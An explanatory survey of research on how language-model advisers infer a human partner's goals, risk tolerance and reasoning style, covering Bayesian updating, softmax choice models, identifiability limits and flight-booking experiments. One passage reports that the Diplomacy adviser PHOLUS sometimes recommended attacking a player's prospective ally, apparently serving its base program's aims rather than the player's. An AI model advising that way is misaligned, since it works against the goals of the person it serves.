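# How language-model advisers infer a partner's goals, risk tolerance and reasoning style

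## What an adviser needs to know about its partner

An adviser is an AI system that recommends actions to a person, its partner, who makes the final choice. Many advisers are now language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, and people consult them about flights, relationships, work and games. Advice that suits one person can be bad for another, so an adviser that works with the same partner over many decisions needs to model what that partner wants, how much risk they accept and how they think. Research on how to do this, and on how well language models do it, draws on machine learning, economics and cognitive psychology.

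Suppose that in each round of a game, a partner chooses between a sure 40 points and a gamble with an equal chance of 100 points or nothing. The gamble gives 50 points on average, but the partner has taken the sure 40 every time. The adviser has the play history, which records the partner's past choices and the situation the partner faced each time, and must recommend a choice for the next round.

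### Goal, risk tolerance and reasoning style

One explanation is the partner's goal. Suppose five rounds remain and the partner needs 200 more points to reach the next level. Taking a sure 40 points each round gives exactly 200, and any gamble risks missing that total. Even someone with no dislike of risk would take the 40 each time, and the adviser should recommend it. If the partner needs 300 points, five sure choices fall short, so the adviser should recommend gambling.

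A partner may be playing to learn or to keep an ally rather than to score points, so a strong move can still be bad advice. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem with PHOLUS, an adviser for the board game *Diplomacy*, in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. PHOLUS is built on Cicero, a program that plays the game itself. When a player expressed interest in an alliance, PHOLUS sometimes recommended aggressive moves against the prospective ally. The researchers suspect that the advice served the aims Cicero would have had in that player's position, and they note that players who will give up some individual advantage for mutual gain may find such advice less useful.

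A second explanation is risk tolerance, meaning how much expected gain the partner will give up to avoid an uncertain outcome. Each sure choice gives up 10 points on average, and the partner may simply think certainty is worth that. If so, the adviser should keep recommending the sure 40 when the difference is 10 points. But if the next gamble offers 200 points or nothing, refusing it gives up 60 points on average, and the partner's earlier refusals don't show whether it would give up that much. The adviser also can't safely rely on a measure of risk tolerance from a different task. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), participants chose among gambles for real stakes before playing a two-player race game, and the risk preference measured by the gambles was nearly unrelated to how they played.

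The third possibility is reasoning style, the regular way a partner reaches choices: how far ahead they look, what they notice, and which errors they repeat. Perhaps this partner remembers a few painful losses and believes that the gamble pays off only one time in three. The gamble would then be worth about 33 points, and 40 would be the better choice. This partner wants points and doesn't mind risk but has the odds wrong, so the adviser can help by telling them the correct odds. If an adviser mistakes a cautious partner for a confused one, it will explain averages that the partner already knows.

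*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) gives clear evidence that an adviser should model its partner's reasoning style as well as its goals. The adviser in the study only makes suggestions, and it has to infer both what the partner values and how the partner's thinking departs from the ideal. The partners were simulated by programs whose preferences and habits were set by the experimenters. In one task, the partner planned a day trip from 100 sights, and about half of the partners refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Suggesting a museum across town to such a partner is useless, however much they like museums. From about a dozen interactions onward, an adviser that inferred whether the partner had this habit led to significantly better trips than one that assumed every partner had it or one that assumed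 none did. However, the adviser knew in advance what kinds of habit to look for, which it would not know with human partners.

In one task, the partner manages a shop's stock. Some partners produce too little because they underestimate demand, and a better forecast would help them. A manager who hates paying for storage would also produce too little, but would need a smaller production plan instead.

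### From a record to a recommendation

Most formal work on the problem uses a small set of concepts from decision theory. Utility is a number that stands for how much a person values an outcome. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) applies this concept in a simple flight-booking task. Each flight has a departure time, duration, number of stops and price, all expressed as numbers. The user, a simulated partner, gives each of these features a weight from −1 for strong dislike to 1 for strong liking, in steps of one half. A flight's utility for that user is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. There are at most 625 combinations of weights, and each is a possible hypothesis about the user's preferences. In each of five rounds, the adviser recommends one of three flights and then learns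 which one the user preferred.

To infer weights from choices, the adviser needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how likely a person with given preferences and beliefs is to pick each option. In the flight task, the user always picks the flight with the highest utility. People are less reliable, so the usual choice model makes an option more likely the more the person values it. Under this model, mistakes happen mostly between options of nearly equal value. A consistency parameter sets how reliably the person picks the option they value most. When it is zero, choices are random, and errors disappear as it grows.

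The adviser starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior. After each piece of evidence, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that made the observed choice likely and lowers the others, which gives its posterior. Suppose an adviser thinks its partner is equally likely to care about price or about time. Its choice model gives the price-minded partner a 90 per cent chance of picking a cheap, slow flight and the time-minded partner a 30 per cent chance. If the partner picks that flight, the probability that they are price-minded rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and a second choice of the same kind raises it to 90. To make a recommendation, the adviser can average each option's utility over all the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, and recommend the option with the highest average, without first settling on one hypothesis.

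The prior can matter a great deal when evidence is scarce. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work through a case in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks and the robot does not know which of two shapes the person wants. The first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second allows it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person builds as if alone, so a block at the side is only twice as likely under the first shape as under the second. If the person wants the first shape but the robot initially gives the second a probability above two thirds, no move the person can make will stop the robot from finishing the wrong one. This is true however rational the robot assumes the person to be. A longer play history reduces the prior's influence, provided the later choices are more likely under one hypothesis than the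 other.

A language model may not do any of this calculation internally when it gives advice. Researchers use the calculation to find the best recommendation given the evidence so far, and can then measure how far a model's recommendations are from it.

### Choices, remarks and answers

An adviser can learn about its partner from more than the play history. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, observe that people reveal some information about their preferences on purpose and the rest unintentionally, and propose treating all of it as choice. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the choice gives the robot information about what it was about to do. Saying one sentence rather than another is also a choice. The adviser must therefore identify the alternatives the person had, which requires guessing when the choice is a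 sentence or a gesture. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

An adviser can use inference from behaviour, which means estimating a partner's preferences from choices the partner makes for their own reasons. This requires no extra effort from the partner, and the choices often have something at stake. The main weakness is that behaviour reveals only some preferences. For example, a *Diplomacy* player who has never had a good opportunity to betray an ally has shown very little about their loyalty. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that people care about much more than their actions can demonstrate, so an adviser has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

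A partner's passing remarks can reveal some preferences that its choices leave unclear. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. The choice alone doesn't show whether the customer likes the airline or likes expensive flights, but the wording suggests the airline. The researchers had pairs of crowd workers play 813 booking games in which one player was assigned preferences over eight flight features and described the flights they wanted. A program then estimated those preferences and used them to pick the best flight from new sets of three, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. The program was right 52.8 per cent of the time using only the flight the speaker referred to, 57.8 per cent using only the wording, and 59.1 per cent using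 both.

Wording helped most early on, because speakers kept repeating the same few strong preferences, while each new choice carried some information about every feature. These figures probably overstate how much remarks reveal. The speakers earned points when their listener chose well, so they had a reason to be informative, and a partner focused on something else will reveal less. The researchers also tested on the 91 games in which the pairs had communicated best.

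The adviser can also ask the partner about their preferences, which is called explicit elicitation. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) has the language model do this in open-ended conversation. Questions can cover situations that have not come up yet. Asking "Do you need a particular total?" would separate two of the explanations for the sure 40 points in a single exchange, while watching the partner's choices might take many rounds. The answer is a stated preference, which can differ from what the partner's choices suggest. De Peuter and Kaski assume that people are unaware of their own biases. If so, partners cannot report those biases, which would make reasoning style harder to ask about than goals or risk tolerance.

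An assistant can use both a person's survey answers and their remarks in conversation, and the two sources can be studied separately. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people discussed relationship advice with a language model over five days. The model drew on an intake survey for one group and on what people had disclosed in earlier conversations for another. For a third group, it had no personal information.

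### Where the problem comes from

The problem comes partly from value learning, the proposal that a machine should learn what people value because nobody can write it down completely. *Value Learning*, an encyclopaedia entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, traces the idea to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey and describes a learner that considers many possible sets of values, weighted by their likelihood. In 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* announced a paper on the subject by Nate Soares. The open questions by then included how to construct systems that "model the preferences of their operators and act accordingly".

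*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) formalises an assistant that sees everything a user does but not the user's goal. The assistant assigns probabilities to possible goals and updates them as the user acts. In one application, it predicts which folder a computer user is trying to reach and offers short cuts. However, the model treats the user's behaviour as a fixed part of the assistant's surroundings, and gives the user no reason to act differently because the assistant is trying to learn from them.

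*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a player too, and it became the standard formal model of a machine that helps one person whose reward it does not know. (Reward is the field's word for utility collected step by step.) A human and a robot play a game in which each sees what the other does and both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows what that reward is, and the robot starts with probabilities over what it might be. The robot serves the human's desires without adopting them. If it learns that the human wants coffee in the morning, it fetches coffee for them but does not want any itself. Because the robot's help depends on what it has learned, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, though neither is written into the rules.

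An example from the same paper shows how teaching changes behaviour. A person makes two items, staples or paperclips, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49, so two staples are worth slightly more than one of each. But a robot that takes the choice of two staples at face value would conclude that the person wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 at first and gains about 4 later. An observer who assumes that people always choose the option with the highest immediate value will misread a partner who is trying to teach.

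The optimal solution to an assistance game requires the person and the robot to follow an agreed plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible with real people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe exact solutions as intractable in general. The robot in these games also takes actions itself, whereas an adviser can only recommend them. De Peuter and Kaski formalised this advisory version, in which the partner's acceptance or rejection of each suggestion provides further evidence about the partner. All of this work concerns one partner at a time. When there are several, people may have reason to mislead the machine about what they want, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*.

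### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can check whether an adviser inferred its partner's preferences correctly if they set those preferences themselves, using a program or an assigned role as the partner. But such a partner may be far easier to read than a person with their own preferences. When a person acts on the advice, researchers can see whether it helped, but they usually don't know what the person wanted.

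| Kind of evidence | Are the partner's true preferences known? | Is the partner human? | Does anyone put the advice to use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Yes, by assumption | No, an idealised chooser | No |
| Experiments with simulated partners | Yes, the experimenter fixes them | No | Sometimes, by the simulated partner |
| Inspection of a model's internals | Usually, because the test partners are simulated | Usually not | No |
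| Records of human play and choice | No; at best a separate measurement exists | Yes | No, the choices are already made |
| Studies with live partners | Rarely, unless the experimenter assigns them | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons of asking with watching | Sometimes; otherwise the partner's own judgements stand in | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Observation of deployed assistants | No | Yes | Often, though the outcome may go unrecorded |

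## What a record of choices can and cannot reveal

An adviser that has only the play history must work backwards from what the partner chose to what the partner wants. The updating from prior to posterior follows Bayes' rule, which for a whole play history is:

posterior(hypothesis) ∝ prior(hypothesis) × P(choice 1 | hypothesis) × P(choice 2 | hypothesis) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the adviser then divides each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the probabilities of the choices together assumes that the partner's preferences and habits stay the same. This assumption fails if the partner is still learning the game or getting tired.

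### The prior and the choice model

Before the first choice, the adviser has only its prior. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, get this prior from a language model. For example, the model estimates how many francs a Swiss traveller of a certain age and income would pay to save an hour, and the researchers convert the answer into a prior over preference weights. On seven sets of human choices, this prior predicted new users' choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a prior with no information. Most of the benefit came from the model's knowledge of the task, and on most of the data sets a description of the particular user added little. The plausible ranges the model gave around its estimates were also far too narrow, and the researchers had to widen them about sixteenfold before the adviser could learn properly from real choices.

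The choice model supplies the other probabilities in the formula. Most of this literature uses the softmax, which economists call the multinomial logit and roboticists call Boltzmann rationality. To find the probability of an option, multiply its value by the consistency parameter, take the exponential, and divide by the sum of the same quantity over all the options. With two options, only the difference in value matters:

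P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−consistency × (value of A − value of B)))

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this formula separately. The two groups interpret it somewhat differently. Economists assume that the person always picks the best option, but for reasons the observer sees only in part, so the choices look random. Machine-learning researchers more often treat the randomness as the person's unreliability. Both interpretations give the same numbers, but the difference should matter to an adviser. A reminder could help a partner who gambled once by mistake, but not one who gambled because they had noticed something about an opponent.

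### Three sure choices

Take again the partner who keeps choosing a sure 40 points over an even chance of 100. Let the consistency parameter be 0.1, and let the value of the gamble be the sure number of points that the partner would find equally good. The probability that they take the sure option is then:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × (40 − value of the gamble)))

A risk-neutral partner values a 50 per cent chance of 100 points at its average, 50 points. A cautious partner whose utility is the square root of points values the same gamble at 25, because its expected utility is half of √100, or 5, which is also the utility of a sure 25 points. A misinformed partner who is risk-neutral but believes the gamble pays off only 30 per cent of the time values it at 30.

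| Partner | Value of the gamble | Probability of the sure choice | Posterior after three sure choices, without the misinformed hypothesis | Posterior after three sure choices, with all three hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50 | 0.269 | 3% | 2% |
| Cautious | 25 | 0.818 | 97% | 57% |
| Misinformed | 30 | 0.731 | – | 41% |

If an adviser considers only the risk-neutral and cautious partners, and starts by treating them as equally likely, its odds on caution triple each time the partner chooses the sure option. After three such choices, it is 97 per cent confident that the partner is cautious. If it also considers the misinformed partner, and starts with all three equally likely, the same choices leave it at 57 per cent for caution and 41 per cent for a mistake about the odds, so most of its earlier confidence came from leaving out a rival explanation.

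An adviser should respect a partner's caution but correct a mistake about the odds, so the advice depends on which one explains the partner's choices. Asking the partner what odds they think they face could settle this in one reply.

Watching for longer seems to help, but only because the adviser assumes that a mistaken partner puts the gamble's chance of paying off at 30 per cent. Under that assumption, the adviser would put caution at 75 per cent after ten sure choices in a row and at 97 per cent after thirty. A partner who thinks the gamble pays off one time in four values it at 25 points, as the cautious partner does. Both take the sure option with the same probability in every round, so the adviser could not tell them apart however many rounds it watched. If the real partner believes in one chance in four and the adviser has only allowed for 30 per cent, a long run of sure choices will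 make the adviser wrongly confident that the partner is cautious.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves the general point. If two possible worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities but require different actions, any procedure that uses only the record will recommend each action equally often in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. More records of the same kind would not change this. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it. With these gambles, the partner's risk tolerance is not identifiable unless the adviser knows what odds the partner believes in. A reliable statement from the partner, an intervention, or a justified reason to rule out one of the worlds would help.

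Goals and risk tolerance can get confused in the same way. Suppose the cautious partner reaches the last round of a game needing 60 points to win, and cares only about winning. The sure 40 guarantees a loss and the gamble wins half the time, so they should gamble however cautious they are. An adviser without information about the target will treat the gamble as evidence of boldness. If it considers only the cautious and risk-neutral hypotheses and starts at 97 per cent for caution, three such last rounds bring it down to 30 per cent, though the partner's attitude to risk hasn't changed. It will then start recommending gambles in ordinary rounds to someone who dislikes them. An adviser that has the risk tolerance right but lacks information about the target does even worse in the last round, because it recommends the sure 40, which guarantees that the partner loses.

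### When the partner's errors are unknown

Some ambiguity is harmless. Adding ten to the utility of every outcome, for example, changes no choice and no piece of advice. A less obvious ambiguity arises when decisions unfold over several steps, even if the adviser has exactly the right choice model. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the theorem that behaviour determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the situation the person is in. Adding a bonus for reaching a position and subtracting it when the partner leaves doesn't change their choices. A partner who makes a move because of where it leads can therefore play identically to one who simply likes making that move. The adviser can ignore this difference until the rules change and the move leads somewhere else.

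Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming any choice model. They describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and has its own biases and blind spots. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more watching can't add anything. The observer still has to split the known behaviour into wants and planning.

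Without further assumptions, every reward function fits. The proof takes one line: pick any reward function, and pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann point to three degenerate pairs in particular. Applied to the partner with the sure 40, they are:

- The partner wants nothing, and takes the 40 by reflex.
- The partner wants to make exactly the choice they make, at every moment and for its own sake, and is perfectly rational.
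- The partner wants to avoid every choice they make, and unfailingly picks the option they want least.

Nobody would believe any of these explanations about a real person, but preferring simpler explanations, the usual remedy in machine learning, does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each degenerate pair is that program with a line or two added, which makes it about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible account of a person would have to include much more, such as the details of their biases. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than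 for wine. A full account would have to include how much stronger.

The sign of a partner's goals is also ambiguous. If we start with the true account of a person, reverse everything they want, and make the planner aim for the opposite of whatever goal it is given, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. So a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a partner who wants points from one who wants to lose them but mistakenly aims to gain them.

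The proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, which is a mild condition. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible accounts are longer than degenerate ones. In support, they point out that people disagree about what is rational, sometimes with their own earlier judgements, and that nobody has found a simple recipe for separating wants from errors. The conjecture seems plausible, but the problem with the sign would remain even if it were false.

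Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows that a reversed explanation need not be absurd. Alice holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and Bob has been betting as if he does. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money, has worked out from the cards that four tens are unlikely, and expects to win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by losing, and has been convinced by his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites here, but each can lead her to call when combined with a sensible way of thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the details of how Alice reached her decision could show which explanation is right. They also grant that, in practice, one could watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but an observer who does this is already assuming a great deal about how people behave.

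A similar trade-off appears under much milder assumptions. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), three things affect a choice between two options: how much more the person values one of them, how much attention they pay to the difference, and a default pull towards one option regardless of value. The log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative) equal attention times the difference in value, plus the default. The cautious partner in the example takes the sure option 82 per cent of the time, a log-odds of 1.5. This fits someone who values the sure option 15 points more, pays attention at a level of 0.1 and has no default. At the same level of attention, it fits equally well someone who would be happier gambling, because they value the gamble 10 points more (which contributes −1), but who has a default pull of 2.5 towards the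 button they usually press. The adviser's prior may favour one account or the other, but if it is wrong, no record of these choices will correct it.

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that they don't come from observation or from a preference for simple explanations alone. An adviser needs some too, and most of the later work can be read as proposing which ones to use.

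### Assumptions that make the problem solvable

One proposal is to model the errors that people are likely to make and infer them together with their preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for a person walking to lunch in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, and others have done it with people's play in games. The model of the walker's choices is a softmax with two additions. The walker may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. They may also give too much weight to the present, like someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Some present-biased walkers foresee that they will give in to temptation and plan around it, and others don't.

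In the researchers' main test, a walker ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the café trip, they take a longer route that avoids a doughnut shop on the direct one, as someone might if they wanted the café but knew doughnuts would tempt them. The program gives a 59 per cent probability that the walker prefers the café, even though the visit counts alone suggest a preference for doughnuts. A version that doesn't model temptation infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as noise.

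The human evidence for this is limited. The researchers showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them, plus or minus 7 points, said the walker preferred the café, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. A separate experiment had a better result. About 70 people wrote their own explanations of a single trip, and the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the program rated highest. Agreement with human judges is still an odd standard, since the walker is fictional and has no real preferences to get right. The method also depends on the researchers' list of errors. Likewise, the adviser in the 40-point example could consider a mistaken belief about the odds only because someone had put that belief on its list.

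Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the errors from data instead, using a neural network that learned how a simulated person plans. They needed two assumptions to overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The first was that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That alone isn't enough, because someone who maximises points in every task still looks the same as someone who minimises the opposite. So the researchers also assumed either that the person is close to optimal, or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

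The simulated people moved around small grids in which a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, some were over- or underconfident, and half of them also made random slips. The researchers inferred each person's preferences, planned the best route for those preferences, and measured how much of the possible reward it earned. The route earned 67 per cent on average when the network was trained to assume a perfect planner, 80 per cent when it assumed a softmax planner, and roughly 85 to 90 per cent when it learned the planner. The results depended heavily on the assumption of near-optimality. When the observer knew none of the rewards and the network did not start out as a good planner, the result was close to zero.

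However, using a neural network to imitate planning itself lowers performance. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, an exact calculation earned 98 per cent and the learned planners about 87. But when the person's only fault was random slips, the exact calculation earned just 9 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, advisers will need to combine known human biases with learning from data. Their network also learned from 8,000 complete plans, far more than an adviser could collect from one partner, so whatever the adviser knows about human error in general would have to come mostly from other people.

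The remaining reply is to watch the partner in more varied situations. This can work, but only if the variety is of the right kind. Raising the prize from 100 to 200 points doesn't separate the cautious partner from the one who believes the chance of winning is one in four, because both then value the gamble at 50. No prize will separate them as long as losing pays nothing. If the prize is 100 and losing pays 36, the cautious partner values the gamble at 64 and the misinformed one at 52. If the alternative is then a sure 58, the cautious partner will gamble about 65 per cent of the time, and the misinformed partner will take the sure points about as often. Tossing a coin in plain view would also work, because it would show the misinformed partner that the odds are even. That partner's chance of taking the sure 40 would fall from 82 to 27 per cent, while the cautious partner's would stay at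 82.

Rawat and Rust report that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant, and that knowing the rewards helps to identify their beliefs. The learner in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) goes further by creating different environments to find out what a softmax player wants. It tries to recover the reward only as precisely as its own decisions require. That seems a sensible aim for an adviser too, since it mostly needs to rank the partner's next few options. But an adviser that only makes recommendations usually can't arrange the partner's situations, so it has to wait for useful ones to come up. Even then, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), comparisons identify differences in reward only for the range of options that people have compared.

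Armstrong and Mindermann's objection still applies. If the planner can be anything, it can work differently in every new situation, and then observing more varied choices need not help. The 36-point consolation prize separates the two partners only because one keeps the same square root, and the other the same false belief, in the new gamble. Shah and colleagues assumed this kind of consistency when they required the person to plan in the same way across similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption because people may well have different biases in different kinds of task.

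### Two mistakes in the choice model

An adviser with reasonable assumptions can still be wrong about which options the partner saw. If the button for the gamble is below the edge of the screen and the partner never scrolls down, they will take the sure 40 whatever their preferences, so three sure choices should leave the adviser's prior unchanged. An adviser that assumes the partner saw both buttons will still become 97 per cent confident that the partner is cautious.

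Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper one beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more. The researchers then simulated many such mistakes, in which a person demonstrated routes across a grid containing lava and a robot was wrong about which routes the person could have taken. In the typical run the mistake did no harm, because the robot chose the same plan it would have chosen without it. The average harm varied greatly with the kind of mistake, and for the worst kind, most of the harm came from a few disastrous runs.

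The disasters happened when the person chose the best of a bad set of options, but the robot imagined a set in which that choice was the worst. In a card game, for example, a partner might have to give up either 50 or 60 points and choose 50. If the adviser thinks the options were to give up 50, 20 or nothing, it infers that the partner wants to lose points, which is the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to assume too many options than too few. This is reasonable when the person did consider the best option, but it wouldn't have helped the peanut shopper, whose robot went wrong by imagining an extra option. An adviser that can see which options were on the partner's screen is better off using those.

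The adviser's inference also depends on the consistency parameter it uses. Suppose the partner is risk-neutral, with a consistency of 0.1, and takes the sure 40 once by mistake. An adviser that starts with equal odds on a risk-neutral and a cautious partner, and uses the right parameter, will put the probability of caution at 75 per cent. If it uses 0.5, it believes that a risk-neutral partner would almost never make that choice, so the single mistake raises the probability of caution to 99 per cent. If the partner then gambles in the next round, the adviser will put the probability of risk-neutrality at 92 per cent. If it uses 0.02, the mistake raises the probability of caution to only 56 per cent. The adviser will need many more rounds to learn anything, but it won't be badly misled in the meantime.

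Underestimating the partner's consistency is therefore usually the safer mistake, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found the same in simulations. If a person never makes mistakes, their true preferences remain among the best explanations of their choices whatever consistency parameter the observer assumes. But if they make a mistake, the probability of that choice under their true preferences shrinks exponentially as the assumed parameter rises. People are also more consistent in some kinds of evidence than others, because some kinds are easier to give. Comparing two plans may be much easier than carrying one out, so an adviser shouldn't assume that a partner who answers comparisons reliably also plays reliably.

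Ghosal and colleagues' remedy is to measure the parameter by giving the person a known goal and seeing how reliably they pursue it. In their simulations, twenty responses, five for each of four goals, were enough to do about as well as an observer that knew the parameter's true value. Fitting the parameter also improved inference from real people. A game adviser could do something similar with a few practice rounds in which the partner has to reach a stated target.

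But a single number for reliability can't describe a partner whose errors all go in the same direction. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that an observer who treats a short-sighted person as merely noisy will misread their preferences, and that this wrong model harms the inference more than the short-sightedness itself. A known bias can even help the observer. For example, a rational person near a dangerous hole backs away whatever rewards lie on the other side, which reveals nothing about which one they prefer, while an overoptimistic person reveals their favourite by heading straight for it.

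No adviser will have a perfect choice model, so it matters whether a slightly wrong one is good enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove that small biases in behaviour, if designed to do as much harm as possible, can make the error in the inferred preferences arbitrarily large. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the choice model, and their experiments with simulated and human data support this.

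## Experiments with simulated partners whose preferences are known

When a real partner turns down a recommendation, it is hard to tell whether the adviser misjudged them or they chose carelessly. Researchers can tell with a simulated partner because they know its preferences. If the task is simple enough, they can also calculate how well an ideal adviser would do with the same play history. They can then estimate how much of the model's error comes from missing information in that history and how much comes from failing to learn from it.

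### Learning from five flight choices

Qiu, Sha and colleagues ran the fullest experiment of this kind in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025). They used the flight-booking task described earlier, in which the adviser recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and learns the simulated user's choice after each. There are 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to all four features. These users never make mistakes, and their preferences never change. After every round, the researchers also test the adviser on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers, so a model can't score well by remembering flights it has seen.

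The standard of comparison is a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice the user makes, it rules out every set of weights that would have favoured a different flight. It then averages the remaining weights and recommends the flight that scores best under that average. It is right 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five, compared with a third for random guessing. Qiu and colleagues treat 81 per cent as the ceiling for any adviser with this evidence.

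The language models were much less accurate than the Bayesian Assistant. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, was right 37 per cent of the time after both the first and fifth rounds. Over the same rounds, GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40 to 42 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45 to 51. The best of the eight models, Llama 3 70B, rose from 45 to 58 per cent, so after five rounds it did as well as the Bayesian Assistant does after one. In addition, 720 people acted as advisers to 48 of the simulated users. Their accuracy rose from 39 to 47 per cent, and when they had little evidence they tended to use simple rules such as recommending the cheapest flight.

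Gemma's recommendations did not improve when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, gave it the flight features as plain numbers, or extended the interaction to 30 rounds. They then gave it the Bayesian Assistant's estimates of the user's preferences in words, so Gemma no longer had to infer them. Its recommendations were still right only 38 per cent of the time. Much of the failure was therefore in turning preferences into a recommendation. An adviser with this weakness would serve a partner badly even if the partner had explained exactly what they wanted.

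These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Qiu and colleagues leave open how models trained to reason at length before answering would perform. The other studies in this section include some models of that kind.

### Training on guesses instead of answers

Qiu and colleagues next fine-tuned three small models, which means they trained them further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. They generated ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 users and trained the models in two ways. In one set of examples, an adviser always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, the Bayesian Assistant made its best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds.

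The guesses taught the models more than the correct answers did. These are the accuracies in the last round, in per cent:

| Model | Training | Flights | Flights, calculated from the model's stated beliefs | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 48 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Correct answers | 61 | 64 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian guesses | 76 | 72 | 66 | 73 |
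| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 47 | 41 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers | 62 | 66 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian guesses | 75 | 72 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 34 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct answers | 53 | 36 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian guesses | 68 | 36 | 59 | 69 |

Training a model on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, which are often wrong, works better than training it on answers that are always correct. In the first round, the correct answer depends on preferences that the user hasn't yet revealed, so a model trained on correct answers has to reproduce choices it can't predict. The Bayesian Assistant's guess always follows from the evidence so far, so each example shows how to use that evidence. Qiu and colleagues similarly expected the guesses to teach a model to stay uncertain and to update.

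The researchers also tested two less interesting explanations for Gemma's improvement. The first was that any errors in the training examples would help by stopping the model from memorising them. However, Gemma reached only 45 per cent when trained on correct answers of which 40 per cent had been replaced with random wrong ones. The second was that Gemma benefited because the Bayesian Assistant started with the right prior, which treated all 624 users as equally common, as they were. When the researchers replaced that prior with one taken from Gemma's own expectations about travellers, the trained model still reached 71 per cent. With the reverse of those expectations, it reached 66 per cent. A good prior therefore helps but explains only part of the gain.

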